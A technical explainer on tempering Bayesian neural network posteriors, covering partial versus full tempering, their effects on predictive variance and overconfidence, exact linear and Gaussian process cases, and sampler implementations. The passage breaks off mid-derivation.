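# Tempering a Bayesian neural network's posterior: effects on predictive variance, and when cooling makes predictions overconfident

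## Weight posteriors, predictive variance and temperature

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), whereas ordinary training settles on one value for each weight. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many weight settings, and the variance of those outputs measures the uncertainty of the prediction. Tempering uses a single number, the temperature, to make the weight distribution sharper or broader than Bayes' rule prescribes. A lower temperature usually reduces the variance of predictions on new inputs. This helps when the variance was too large, but does harm when the variance becomes too small for the network's errors, which makes its predictions overconfident.

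### From weights to predictions

Bayes' rule multiplies two functions of the weights w. The prior, p(w), gives the plausibility of each weight setting before any data arrive; the usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the outcomes in the training data D. For independent data points it is a product with one factor per point. Multiplying the two and rescaling the result to integrate to one gives the posterior:

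p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) p(w)

In regression, where the outcome is a number, the likelihood is usually a Gaussian centred on the network's output f(x, w), with variance σ² representing noise in the outcomes. In classification, the network outputs a probability for each class. In both cases, the posterior is closely related to ordinary training. The negative log of a classifier's likelihood is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary training minimises, and the negative log of a Gaussian prior is the familiar penalty on large weights. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) explain in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that the posterior gives high probability to networks with low loss.

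To predict the outcome y at a new input x, one averages over the posterior:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

This integral has no closed form for a neural network, so practitioners draw weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and average their predictions. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat ordinary training as a crude version of the same calculation that replaces the posterior with a single spike at the best weights. The two methods give nearly the same answer when the posterior is narrow or when the output barely changes across it. But modern networks have far more weights than the data can determine, and many different settings fit about equally well, so the average can differ substantially from any one network's prediction.

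### The two parts of predictive variance

Predictive variance at an input x has two sources, and the law of total variance separates them exactly:

total variance at x = average over w of σ²(x, w) + variance over w of f(x, w)

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2017) uses this split for Bayesian neural networks. The first term is the aleatoric part, the noise that each network predicts in the outcome. The second is the epistemic part, which measures how much the networks' predictions differ. More data normally shrinks the epistemic part but does not remove the aleatoric part.

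Suppose three networks drawn from the posterior receive the same input. Their mean predictions are 7, 10 and 13, and their noise variances are 3, 4 and 5. The average noise variance is 4. The mean predictions average 10, so their variance, which is the epistemic part, is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, and the total predictive variance is 4 + 6 = 10. (Dividing by three treats the three networks as the whole posterior; to estimate the variance of a larger posterior from three draws, one would divide by two.) If cooling moves the mean predictions to 9, 10 and 11 and leaves the noise variances unchanged, the epistemic part falls ninefold, from 6 to about 0.67, but the total falls only from 10 to about 4.67.

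So a statement that tempering "halved the variance" means little unless it specifies which variance. Many regression models use one constant σ² for all inputs, and *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) points out that uncertainty then varies between inputs only through the epistemic term. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) use both quantities in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. Their theorems exclude the noise, while their comparisons of full predictive distributions on real datasets include it. Average held-out variance is either quantity averaged over inputs not used in training.

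The same split holds for a yes/no label. If a network gives "yes" the probability p, the variance of the label under that network is p(1 − p), so the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) and the epistemic part is the variance of p, as in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020). Three networks with probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have an aleatoric part of about 0.153 and an epistemic part of about 0.007. If the probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the parts are about 0.133 and 0.027. Both pairs add up to 0.16, because the total depends only on the average probability, which is 0.8 in both cases. In classification, tempering can therefore change how much the sampled networks disagree without changing the total variance.

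### Partial and full tempering

Tempering comes in two forms, and the difference lies in what the power 1/T covers:

Partial tempering: p(D|w)^(1/T) p(w)

Full tempering: [p(D|w) p(w)]^(1/T)

Each expression must be rescaled to integrate to one. At T = 1, both are the ordinary posterior. Cooling means setting T below 1, which makes the power greater than 1, and warming means setting T above 1.

Cooling can be understood as counting the data repeatedly. The log-likelihood is a sum with one term per data point, and partial tempering multiplies every term by 1/T. At T = 1/2, the result is exactly the posterior for a dataset in which each point appears twice, and at T = 0.1, ten times. The repeats add no new information, so Wenzel and colleagues object that cold posteriors overcount the evidence. Wilson and Izmailov answer that empirical Bayes, which is widely accepted, also uses the data twice,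 since it sets the prior by how well the model accounts for the same training data.

Full tempering repeats the data in the same way and also sharpens the prior. Raising a Gaussian prior of variance v to the power 1/T gives another Gaussian, of variance Tv. Full tempering with prior variance v is therefore the same as partial tempering with prior variance Tv, as Aitchison (2020) sets out in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*. The two methods can reach the same posteriors if the prior variance is retuned at each temperature, but not if it stays fixed.

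Full tempering multiplies the entire log posterior by one constant, so its peaks stay in place while their relative heights change. Partial tempering changes the balance between data and prior, which moves the peaks. Odgers and colleagues prefer full tempering because, with a Gaussian posterior, it changes only the variance, whereas partial tempering also changes the mean.

The two forms give different results in a toy case with two possible weight settings, A and B. The prior odds are four to one for A, and the likelihood ratio is three to one for B. The table gives the posterior probability of B.

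| Temperature | Partial tempering | Full tempering |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| very large | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Partial cooling eventually puts all the probability on B, the maximum likelihood setting, while full cooling puts it on A, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting, which has the highest product of likelihood and prior. Partial warming returns B to its prior probability of 0.20, while full warming leads to an even split. In the column for partial tempering, the two settings become equally probable at about T = 0.79, between T = 1 and T = 1/2. Because the prior and the data disagree, mild partial cooling therefore spreads this posterior out before further cooling sharpens it.

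### The limits in a real network

Many weight settings of a neural network may fit the training data equally well. Because their likelihoods are equal at every temperature, the prior alone determines their relative probabilities, and partial cooling does not change them. A partially tempered posterior near T = 0 can therefore keep considerable variance at inputs that the training data do not constrain, even though its predictions are nearly certain at the training points.

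Full cooling removes that remaining spread, leaving only the highest peaks of the posterior. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, compare the result to a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of a handful of separately trained networks. However, multiple peaks survive at T = 0 only if they are exactly equal in height. Such ties exist because swapping two hidden units leaves a network's output unchanged, but networks tied in this way make identical predictions and contribute no predictive variance. The comparison to an ensemble better describes very low temperatures, or samplers that settle into the nearest peak.

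As the temperature rises, a partially tempered posterior approaches the prior. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) starts its sampler at infinite temperature, where the data have no influence, and cools it gradually to T = 1. It uses tempering only to explore a posterior with several peaks, and its final answer is the ordinary posterior. Under full tempering with a Gaussian prior, the variance Tv instead grows without limit as T rises, so the distribution keeps flattening and never converges.

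### Is tempering just a different noise model?

For regression with a fixed noise variance, partial tempering has the same effect on the weight posterior as changing the assumed noise variance. A Gaussian with variance σ², raised to the power 1/T, is proportional to a Gaussian with variance Tσ². The weight posterior at T = 1/4 is therefore the one an untempered model would reach if it assumed a quarter of the noise variance. Wilson and Izmailov use this to argue that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior under another likelihood. They add that the two models predict the same means but different variances, because the tempered model adds noise of variance σ² to each new outcome and the untempered model adds Tσ². Any report of total predictive variance after tempering therefore has to state which noise variance was used.

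The argument does not carry over to classifiers so easily. If a network gives two classes probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, tempering at T = 1/2 squares them to 0.36 and 0.16, which sum to 0.52. For a network with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the squares sum to 0.82. Turning the squares back into probabilities means dividing by a sum that depends on the weights, which changes the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues raise this objection and mention one repair, assigning the missing probability to an event that cannot happen, but they reject it as un-Bayesian. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) instead moves the weight-dependent factor into the prior, so that the tempered posterior becomes a proper Bayesian posterior for a changed likelihood and prior.

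### Names and symbols

Researchers use "cold" and "tempered" inconsistently. Aitchison and Odgers and colleagues call the full form "cold" and the partial form "tempered". Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, use the more explicit term "tempered likelihood posterior" for the partial form. But Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, define a "tempered posterior" by the full formula, while Wilson and Izmailov call the partial form "cold" when T < 1.

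Recent papers do not fully agree on terminology. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, study full tempering and call the partial kind "posterior tempering". *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) uses "likelihood tempering", which is probably the least ambiguous name. The older labels in statistics are Safe Bayes, generalized Bayesian inference and fractional Bayesian inference.

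Symbols cause more confusion than names. Aitchison's paper uses λ for the temperature of the partial form, so the likelihood is raised to the power 1/λ, while *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* uses λ for the power itself. A value of 0.1 therefore means strong cooling in the first paper and strong warming in the second. Checking the formulas before comparing two reported temperatures helps prevent misreading them.

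### Underconfidence, overconfidence and the role of T = 1

A model is underconfident when its predictions are more uncertain than its errors warrant, and overconfident when they are less uncertain. In the regression example above, total predictive variance was 10. If squared errors at such inputs average 5, the model is underconfident; if they average 20, it is overconfident. A classifier that assigns its chosen answers a probability of 0.8 but is right 95% of the time is also underconfident. Calibration measures make such comparisons systematic. Odgers and colleagues instead compare an approximation with the exact posterior, and call it underconfident if it has more predictive variance. The two standards agree on average when the model's assumptions are correct, but when they are wrong, an approximation can match the exact posterior perfectly and still have too much or too little predictive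 variance for its errors.

If the prior and likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, and the inference is exact, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average and any tempering should make them worse. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that deep networks predicted held-out data best at temperatures well below 1. This was surprising because it pointed to a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the inference.

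The theory has held in experiments where the data came from a known model. Aitchison generated data from a Gaussian process, a standard probability model for smooth functions, and found that T = 1 was best under partial tempering for both regression and classification. Wenzel and colleagues generated labels with small networks drawn from the prior and found that T = 1 was also best under full tempering.

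With real data, T = 1 is not guaranteed to be best. Wilson and Izmailov argue that it would be surprising if it were, because every model of real data is wrong in some way. They would tune the temperature routinely, whereas Wenzel and colleagues would rather find the fault and fix it.

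## What tempering does to variance in models that can be solved exactly

Linear regression is a neural network without hidden layers. Its output is x·w, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, its posterior is Gaussian at every temperature, and a short formula gives the variance. The formula shows the effect of each kind of tempering without the added effects of samplers and approximations.

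### The tempered posterior of linear regression

Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per data point, and y the list of outcomes. The noise has variance σ², and each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero with precision a. (Precision is the inverse of variance, so a large a means a narrow prior.) Up to a constant, the log of the partially tempered posterior is

−‖y − Xw‖² / (2Tσ²) − a‖w‖² / 2

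where ‖·‖² denotes a sum of squares. Both terms are quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian, and collecting the quadratic parts gives its precision matrix, X′X/(Tσ²) + aI, where X′ is the transpose of X and I is the identity matrix. The inverse of this matrix is the covariance, and the peak of the expression is the mean:

Partial tempering: covariance (X′X/(Tσ²) + aI)⁻¹, mean (X′X + aTσ²I)⁻¹X′y

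Full tempering divides the precision matrix by T and leaves the peak where it was:

Full tempering: covariance T(X′X/σ² + aI)⁻¹, mean (X′X + aσ²I)⁻¹X′y

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) derives the partial formula in the same way, writing τ for 1/T. Kapoor and colleagues list both covariances, but their mean for partial tempering has a stray factor of 1/T in front of X′X, which would make the mean shrink to zero as T falls. The correct mean approaches the least-squares estimate, the weights that fit the training data best.

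The formulas become simpler along the eigenvectors of X′X, a set of perpendicular directions in which the posterior treats the weights as independent. Odgers and colleagues use these directions to compare exact and approximate posteriors. In each direction a single number d, the data precision, measures how tightly the training data determine the weight. The posterior variance in that direction is

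- 1/(d + a) at T = 1,
- 1/(d/T + a) under partial tempering,
- T/(d + a) under full tempering.

### An example with three directions

Suppose a = 1 and three directions have data precisions of 100, 1 and 0. The data determine the weight well in the first direction and weakly in the second, but not at all in the third, because the training inputs never vary in that direction.

The variance of the output at an input x is x′Σx, where Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. Its average over held-out inputs is the posterior variance in each direction times the mean square of the inputs in that direction, summed over directions. Suppose the held-out inputs have mean squares of 1, 0.01 and 0 in the three directions. A training set of 100 points with the same mean squares and a noise variance of 1 would produce the data precisions above.

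| Direction | T = 1 | Partial cooling, T = 0.1 | Full cooling, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data precision 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 0.00099 |
| Data precision 1 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.05 |
| Data precision 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average held-out variance (weights only) | 0.0149 | 0.0019 | 0.0015 |

Partial and full cooling give nearly the same average held-out variance, but their variances in the unseen direction differ tenfold. This difference barely affects the average because the held-out inputs resemble the training inputs, and so hardly vary in directions that the training data don't constrain. If new inputs varied equally in all three directions, with a mean square of 1 in each, the average variance would be 1.51 at T = 1. Partial cooling would lower it to 1.09 and full cooling to 0.15. A comparison on a standard test set alone could therefore easily suggest that the two methods are interchangeable,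 even though they give very different uncertainty on unusual inputs.

Partial cooling multiplies the variance in a direction by T(d + a)/(d + aT). This factor is close to T where the data precision d is much larger than the prior precision a, and it is 1 where d is zero. It is never below T, so partial cooling never removes more variance than full cooling at the same temperature. In the weakly determined direction, the factor is 0.18.

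Partial and full tempering also give different variances under warming. At T = 10, partial tempering gives variances of 0.091, 0.91 and 1 in the three directions, none of them above the prior variance. Full tempering gives 0.099, 5 and 10. Average held-out variance rises to 0.100 under partial warming and 0.149 under full warming.

### How partial tempering moves the mean

In each direction, the posterior mean under partial tempering is the least-squares estimate multiplied by d/(d + aT). In the weakly determined direction, this factor is 0.5 at T = 1 and 0.91 at T = 0.1. If the least-squares estimate there is 2, the posterior mean is 1 at T = 1. Partial cooling to T = 0.1 raises it to 1.82, while full cooling leaves it at 1.

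*The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* gives formulas for partial cooling as the temperature approaches zero. When the training inputs vary in every direction, the exact posterior of a linear model shrinks to a single point, which gives the least-squares prediction. The unseen direction in the example above is an exception because it keeps its prior at every temperature.

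The shift matters for confidence because it changes the errors as well as the stated variance. Suppose the prior and the noise variance are both correct. In the weakly determined direction, the least-squares estimate has an error variance of 1/d = 1. At T = 1, the squared error of the posterior mean, averaged over true weights drawn from the prior, is 0.5, which equals the stated variance, as it should. Partial cooling lowers the stated variance to 0.091 but makes the predictions worse, raising the average squared error to 0.83, because the mean follows the noise in the training data more closely. Full cooling lowers the stated variance to 0.05 and leaves the error at 0.5. Both cooled posteriors are overconfident, with average squared errors nine or ten times their stated variances.

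When the prior is wrong, the shift in the mean can help. If the true weight in this direction is 4, four prior standard deviations from zero, the expected squared error is 4.25 at T = 1, mostly because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. Partial cooling to T = 0.1 weakens that pull and reduces the error to 0.96. Full cooling leaves the mean unchanged, so the error stays at 4.25. The posterior variance after partial cooling is only 0.091, about a tenth of the remaining error, so the posterior is still overconfident even though its mean is more accurate.

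Full tempering leaves the mean unchanged, which Odgers and colleagues count as an advantage. They want to bring an approximate posterior closer to the exact one, and in their linear setting the approximation already has the right mean. For a model with a poor prior, however, the fixed mean is a limitation.

### Tempering the noise as well

The variances so far include only uncertainty about the weights. A new outcome also contains noise, and researchers disagree about whether the temperature should apply to that noise. This can matter far more than the choice between partial and full tempering. With a noise variance of 1, the three-direction example gives the following averages at T = 0.1.

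| What the temperature changes | Weight part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (T = 1) | 0.0149 | 1 | 1.0149 |
| Weights, by partial tempering | 0.0019 | 1 | 1.0019 |
| Weights, by full tempering | 0.0015 | 1 | 1.0015 |
| Weights, by partial tempering, and noise | 0.0019 | 0.1 | 0.1019 |
| Weights, by full tempering, and noise | 0.0015 | 0.1 | 0.1015 |
| Noise only | 0.0149 | 0.1 | 0.1149 |

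Cooling the weights tenfold lowers the total predictive variance by just over 1% if the noise variance stays fixed. If the noise variance also shrinks, the total falls about tenfold, however the weights are tempered.

Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, describe these options in a general form and explain why tempering the weights alone cannot repair a wrong noise model. At any fixed temperature, the posterior concentrates on the best available weights as data accumulate. The predictive distribution then consists almost entirely of the assumed noise, which does not depend on the temperature. They propose the method in the last row of the table, which keeps the ordinary posterior and raises only the density of the new outcome to a power. For Gaussian noise, this replaces σ² with Tσ² in the prediction. They are mainly interested in warming, which fattens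 the tails of a model that assigns too little probability to extreme outcomes such as large insurance claims.

McLatchie and colleagues prove this more generally. They show that if a model's posterior concentrates as data accumulate, all temperatures within a fixed range eventually give nearly identical predictions, as long as the noise term is not tempered. In their simplest case, the model estimates the mean of a Gaussian with known variance 1 and a flat prior. They measure the loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra NLL compared with the true distribution, and T = 1 minimises it. With two data points, their formula gives an expected loss of 0.203 at T = 1 and 0.239 at T = 0.1. With 100 points, the losses are 0.00498 and 0.00500, a difference too small to detect in practice.

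The same paper also shows that warming can help in small samples when the prior is good. With a narrow prior centred on the true mean, values of T above 1 beat T = 1 until there are enough data to outweigh the prior. This is consistent with the rule that T = 1 is best on average for a correct model, because that rule averages over true values drawn from the prior, whereas here the true value is always at the prior's centre.

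It is uncertain how far this carries over to neural networks. McLatchie and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks never meet their assumptions. The example shows one reason, because more data of the same kind does not shrink the posterior variance in the unseen direction. At inputs that depend on such directions, the weight part of the predictive variance can remain large, and full tempering can still change it.

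Some papers also use "tempering" for an adjustment made after inference. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) multiplies the entire predictive variance, including noise, by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen by NLL on validation data. In linear regression, this gives the same predictions as full tempering of the weights with the noise tempered too. In a nonlinear network, the two would generally differ, because rescaling the predictive variance doesn't change the weight posterior.

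### Gaussian processes and the wrong noise level

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, extend the result for full tempering from linear regression to Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process puts a prior on functions directly, through a kernel K(x, x′) that gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The extension matters here because a neural network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its hidden layers become wider. For a new outcome at input x, the predictive mean and variance are

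mean = K(x, X)(K(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = K(x, x) − K(x, X)(K(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹K(X, x) + σ²

Full tempering, as Adlam and colleagues define it, replaces K with TK and σ² with Tσ². The factors of T cancel in the predictive mean, but one remains in every term of the variance, so the tempered prediction has the original mean and exactly T times the original variance, including the noise. Tuning T on validation data is equivalent to tuning the overall scale of the prior and the noise together, which is a standard form of empirical Bayes. In this setting, cooling is ordinary Bayesian inference under different assumptions, so the objection that it overcounts the data is much weaker. Adlam and colleagues point out that classification has no such exact equivalence.

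Their experiment tests what happens when the assumed noise is wrong. They drew 100 inputs from a standard Gaussian, generated a smooth function from a known kernel, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They fitted the data with the correct kernel but three different noise assumptions, and measured NLL at a range of temperatures.

| Assumed noise (standard deviation) | Compared with the true 0.1 | Best temperature |
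|---|---|---|
| 1 | too high | below 1 |
| 0.1 | correct | 1 |
| 0.01 | too low | above 1 |

A short calculation explains the pattern. If a prediction has error e and variance v at T = 1, its NLL at temperature T is ½ log(2πTv) + e²/(2Tv). Averaging over held-out points and minimising over T gives

best T = average of e²/v

Under this kind of tempering, the best temperature is the ratio of squared errors to predicted variances. It is below 1 when the untempered model is underconfident and above 1 when it is overconfident. With an assumed noise variance of 1 instead of 0.01, most errors are much smaller than the model predicts, and cooling corrects the overall scale of the predicted variances.

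Full tempering corrects only the scale of the variance and leaves the mean unchanged. That mean is too smooth, because a model that assumes too much noise treats real structure in the data as random. Partial tempering works better here. It replaces σ² with Tσ² in the matrix inverse but leaves K unchanged, so at T = 0.01 the assumed noise variance of 1 becomes the true value of 0.01. This gives the correct mean and the correct uncertainty about the function. The prediction is then correct if the final noise term is also multiplied by 0.01, but badly underconfident if that term stays at 1.

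This is the opposite of what Odgers and colleagues prefer for their own problem. Partial tempering with tempered noise corrects the error directly if only the noise level is wrong, and full tempering does so if the kernel and the noise are too large by the same factor. The experiment by Adlam and colleagues shows that misestimating the noise can by itself produce a best temperature below 1, but it uses a single small synthetic problem and does not establish how often real networks have this error.

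Some practical uses of tempered Gaussian processes warm the posterior instead of cooling it. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) tempers the model that guides a search for the best value of a function that is resource-intensive to evaluate. The method compares the estimated noise variance with the mean squared error, and lowers the power 1/T below 1 when the errors are larger than noise can explain. Under the paper's stated conditions, the power tends to 1 for a correct model and to a smaller value for a wrong one.

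### When cooling raises the variance

In linear regression and Gaussian process regression with fixed settings, the posterior variance depends on the training inputs but not on the outcomes. *BAM* (2022) states this for the mean of a Gaussian with known noise, where every additional observation reduces the variance whatever its value. Cooling acts like repeating the data, so it can only reduce the variance in these models.

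Most other models lack this guarantee. *Covariance-Informed Subspace* (2026) shows that, outside the linear-Gaussian case, data reduce variance only on average over the possible observations, and it gives examples of observations that do not reduce it. This weaker guarantee does not extend to cooling, because it applies to new observations drawn from the model, not to copies of old ones.

A general formula shows when cooling raises the variance. Let ℓ(w) be the log-likelihood of the training data under weights w, and let g(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights. Under partial tempering, its average is

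E[g] = ∫ g(w) p(D|w)^(1/T) p(w) dw / ∫ p(D|w)^(1/T) p(w) dw

Differentiating p(D|w)^(1/T) with respect to 1/T produces a factor of ℓ(w). Applying the quotient rule then gives

dE[g]/d(1/T) = E[gℓ] − E[g]E[ℓ] = Cov(g, ℓ)

*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026) proves this identity for any model in which the averages exist, and *Practical calibration of the temperature parameter in Gibbs posteriors* (2020) proves it for general loss functions. *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence* (2012) uses the special case g = ℓ, in which the covariance becomes the variance of ℓ. Because a variance cannot be negative, partial cooling never lowers the average log-likelihood of the training data, though it can either raise or lower predictive variance.

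To find its derivative, write the variance of a network's output f at some input as E[f²] − (E f)² and apply the identity to both parts:

d Var(f)/d(1/T) = Cov(f², ℓ) − 2 E[f] Cov(f, ℓ) = Cov((f − E f)², ℓ)

Cooling lowers the variance when the weight settings whose predictions are far from the average tend to fit the training data worse, and raises it when they tend to fit better. Under full tempering, the same formula holds with ℓ plus the log prior in place of ℓ.

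Linear regression provides a check. In a direction with data precision d, prior precision a and posterior variance v = 1/(d/T + a), the log-likelihood is a downward parabola in the weight, and the covariance is −dv². Differentiating v with respect to 1/T gives the same result. This derivative is negative in every direction that the data inform, so cooling always reduces the variance there.

The effect has the opposite sign in a model with three hypotheses, which predict −1, 0 and 1 at a new input. Their prior probabilities are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and the training data are e (about 2.7) times as likely under each outer hypothesis as under the middle one. By symmetry the average prediction is always 0, so the variance equals the total probability of the outer hypotheses. The table gives this variance, which reflects only uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

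| Temperature | Partial tempering | Full tempering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.044 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.001 |

Partial cooling almost quadruples the variance as T falls from 1 to 0.25, whereas full cooling almost eliminates it. The prior concentrates on one moderate prediction, while the data support two extreme ones equally. Partial cooling gives the data more weight, which moves probability from the moderate prediction to the extreme ones. Full cooling also strengthens the prior, which outweighs the data here, so probability concentrates on the moderate prediction.

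Variance that rises under partial cooling can fall again with further cooling. Suppose one outer hypothesis has a log-likelihood advantage over the middle of 0.9 instead of 1. The variance is 0.22 at T = 1 and rises to 0.81 at T = 0.25. By T = 0.025 it has fallen to 0.07, because further cooling magnifies the small difference in log-likelihood between the two outer hypotheses until one of them dominates. Measuring variance at only two temperatures could therefore miss the peak.

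Something similar could happen in a neural network if the prior gives most weight to simple functions, while the data support several complicated functions that agree at the training points and disagree elsewhere. The three-hypothesis example proves that the effect is possible but doesn't show how common it is. For a given network, one can estimate the derivative from posterior samples at T = 1 alone, by computing the covariance between each sample's log-likelihood on the training data and the squared distance of its prediction from the average prediction at the input of interest.

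Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, base a diagnostic tool on this kind of calculation. They also estimate the posterior at nearby temperatures by weighting each existing sample by p(D|w)^(1/T − 1). The method works only for small changes in temperature, because larger ones put almost all the weight on a few samples, and their software warns the user when this happens. In a large network, even a small change may be too much. If two samples differ by 10 in log-likelihood, moving 1/T from 1 to 1.5 gives one about 150 times the weight of the other.

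For classifiers, the formula applies separately to each part of the variance. If a network assigns probability p to "yes", the epistemic part changes at the rate Cov((p − E p)², ℓ). The total variance of the label, E p × (1 − E p), changes at the rate (1 − 2 E p) Cov(p, ℓ). These rates can have opposite signs, so cooling can make the sampled networks disagree more about an input while the averaged prediction becomes more certain.

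Plummer offers some evidence from an actual network. He sampled partially tempered posteriors of a network with ten hidden units, using data generated by another network. As the temperature fell, the effective number of active units decreased, and the variance of that number, multiplied by 1/T, peaked at an intermediate temperature. He reads the peak as a region where the posterior is split between networks with different structures. Such a split could make predictive variance rise under cooling, but the experiment did not measure variance on held-out inputs. Multiplying by 1/T can also create a peak even when the variance itself only falls.

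## Producing a tempered posterior for a neural network

The exact formulas for linear regression do not extend to a network with hidden layers, so practitioners must sample from its tempered posterior or approximate it. Langevin sampling moves the weights randomly so that they visit each region in proportion to its probability. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, and a Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the weights of one trained network. The temperature enters each method in a different place.

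| Method | Partial tempering | Full tempering |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin sampling | Multiply the noise by √T and the log prior by T | Multiply the noise by √T |
| Variational inference | Multiply the KL term by T | Multiply only the entropy term by T |
| Laplace approximation | Divide the data curvature by T | Multiply the whole covariance by T |

### Langevin sampling

Let U(w) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w). This is the energy, or the training loss summed over the data plus the penalty on large weights. The simplest Langevin update is

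w ← w − s∇U(w) + √(2sT) ξ

where s is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise of variance 1 for each weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards high posterior probability, and the noise pushes them away again. With small steps and a long run, the visited weights follow exp(−U(w)/T), which is the fully tempered posterior. At T = 0 the noise vanishes and only gradient descent remains, a connection that *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives as one reason to study such samplers.

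Wenzel and colleagues use a version with momentum m, a running record of recent steps:

m ← (1 − hγ)m − h∇U(w) + √(2hγT) ξ

w ← w + hm

Here h is the time step and γ is the friction, which affects the speed of convergence but not the final distribution. For n training points, a learning rate η and a momentum setting β, they derive h = √(η/n) and γ = (1 − β)√(n/η). This makes hγ = 1 − β, so the noise has standard deviation √(2(1 − β)T). They set β = 0.98, which gives a standard deviation of 0.2 at T = 1 and 0.02 at T = 0.01. Without the noise, the update is exactly stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

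Turning down the noise cools the prior as well as the likelihood. To temper the likelihood alone, one keeps the noise at temperature T and changes the energy to

−log p(D|w) − T log p(w)

Dividing this by T multiplies the log-likelihood by 1/T and leaves the prior unchanged. With a Gaussian prior, the change multiplies the weight penalty by T, or equivalently divides the prior variance by T, as Aitchison's conversion between the two forms implies. Kapoor and colleagues describe another method, which leaves the noise at T = 1 and raises the likelihood to a power. They write that power as T, but their definition requires 1/T. In the simple update, the two methods produce identical steps if the second uses a step size T times as large.

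*Efficient Bayesian Sampling with Langevin Birth-Death Dynamics* (2025) shows that rescaling the noise is enough for ordinary Langevin sampling, but samplers that transform the weights can require other changes. For example, when a sampler confines the parameters to a box, the term that keeps them inside must also change with the temperature.

### Unintended heat

In practice, a sampler takes steps of finite size and estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a small random subset of the data. Both usually spread the samples out as if the temperature were higher than intended. For a Gaussian posterior with precision p in some direction, the simple Langevin update with step size s settles at a variance of T/(p(1 − sp/2)) instead of T/p, where T is the temperature. If sp = 0.5, the variance is a third too large at every temperature.

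Minibatch noise causes a larger relative error in temperature for cold posteriors. If the gradient estimate has variance g, each update with step size s gains an extra variance of s²g, which has the same effect as raising the temperature T by sg/2. This increase does not shrink when T does. An increase of 0.01 is a 1% error at T = 1, but it gives a run intended for T = 0.001 an effective temperature of 0.011, eleven times the intended value.

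Wenzel and colleagues reduce these errors in two ways. Preconditioning rescales each layer's steps using gradient sizes estimated from 32 minibatches, and keeps the scales fixed between estimates. Cyclical stepping starts each cycle with large steps and shrinks them towards zero, so that the sampler moves quickly at first and accurately at the end. For their image classifier, they ran 1,500 passes through the data, discarded the first 150, and kept the network from the end of each later 50-pass cycle, which gave 27 networks.

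Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced the cyclical schedule in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*. It uses large steps to find new peaks of the posterior and small steps to sample around each one. They set T = 0 in the first part of a cycle and T = 1 in the second, so only samples from the second part belong to the posterior. *On Cyclical MCMC Sampling* (2024) finds that such methods do not in general converge to the correct distribution. In a simulated mixture of Gaussians with unequal variances, the sampler gave the components the wrong weights. Convergence requires fast enough mixing and a suitable schedule. Without them, a sampler may represent each peak well but visit the peaks in the wrong proportions, and so give the wrong predictive variance.

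### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a distribution q(w) from a convenient family by minimising its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target, which is the average under q of log q minus the log of the target density. For the partially tempered posterior, this is

E_q[log q(w) − log p(w) − (1/T) log p(D|w)] + constant

= KL(q ‖ prior) − (1/T) E_q[log p(D|w)] + constant

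The constant comes from rescaling the posterior to integrate to one, and it does not depend on q. Multiplying the rest by T leaves the best q unchanged and gives

T × KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(D|w)]

Weighting the KL term of the usual variational objective by T produces partial tempering, as Wenzel and colleagues show. Setting T = 1 recovers the usual objective. The argument holds for any prior and any family of distributions.

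The same steps for full tempering give

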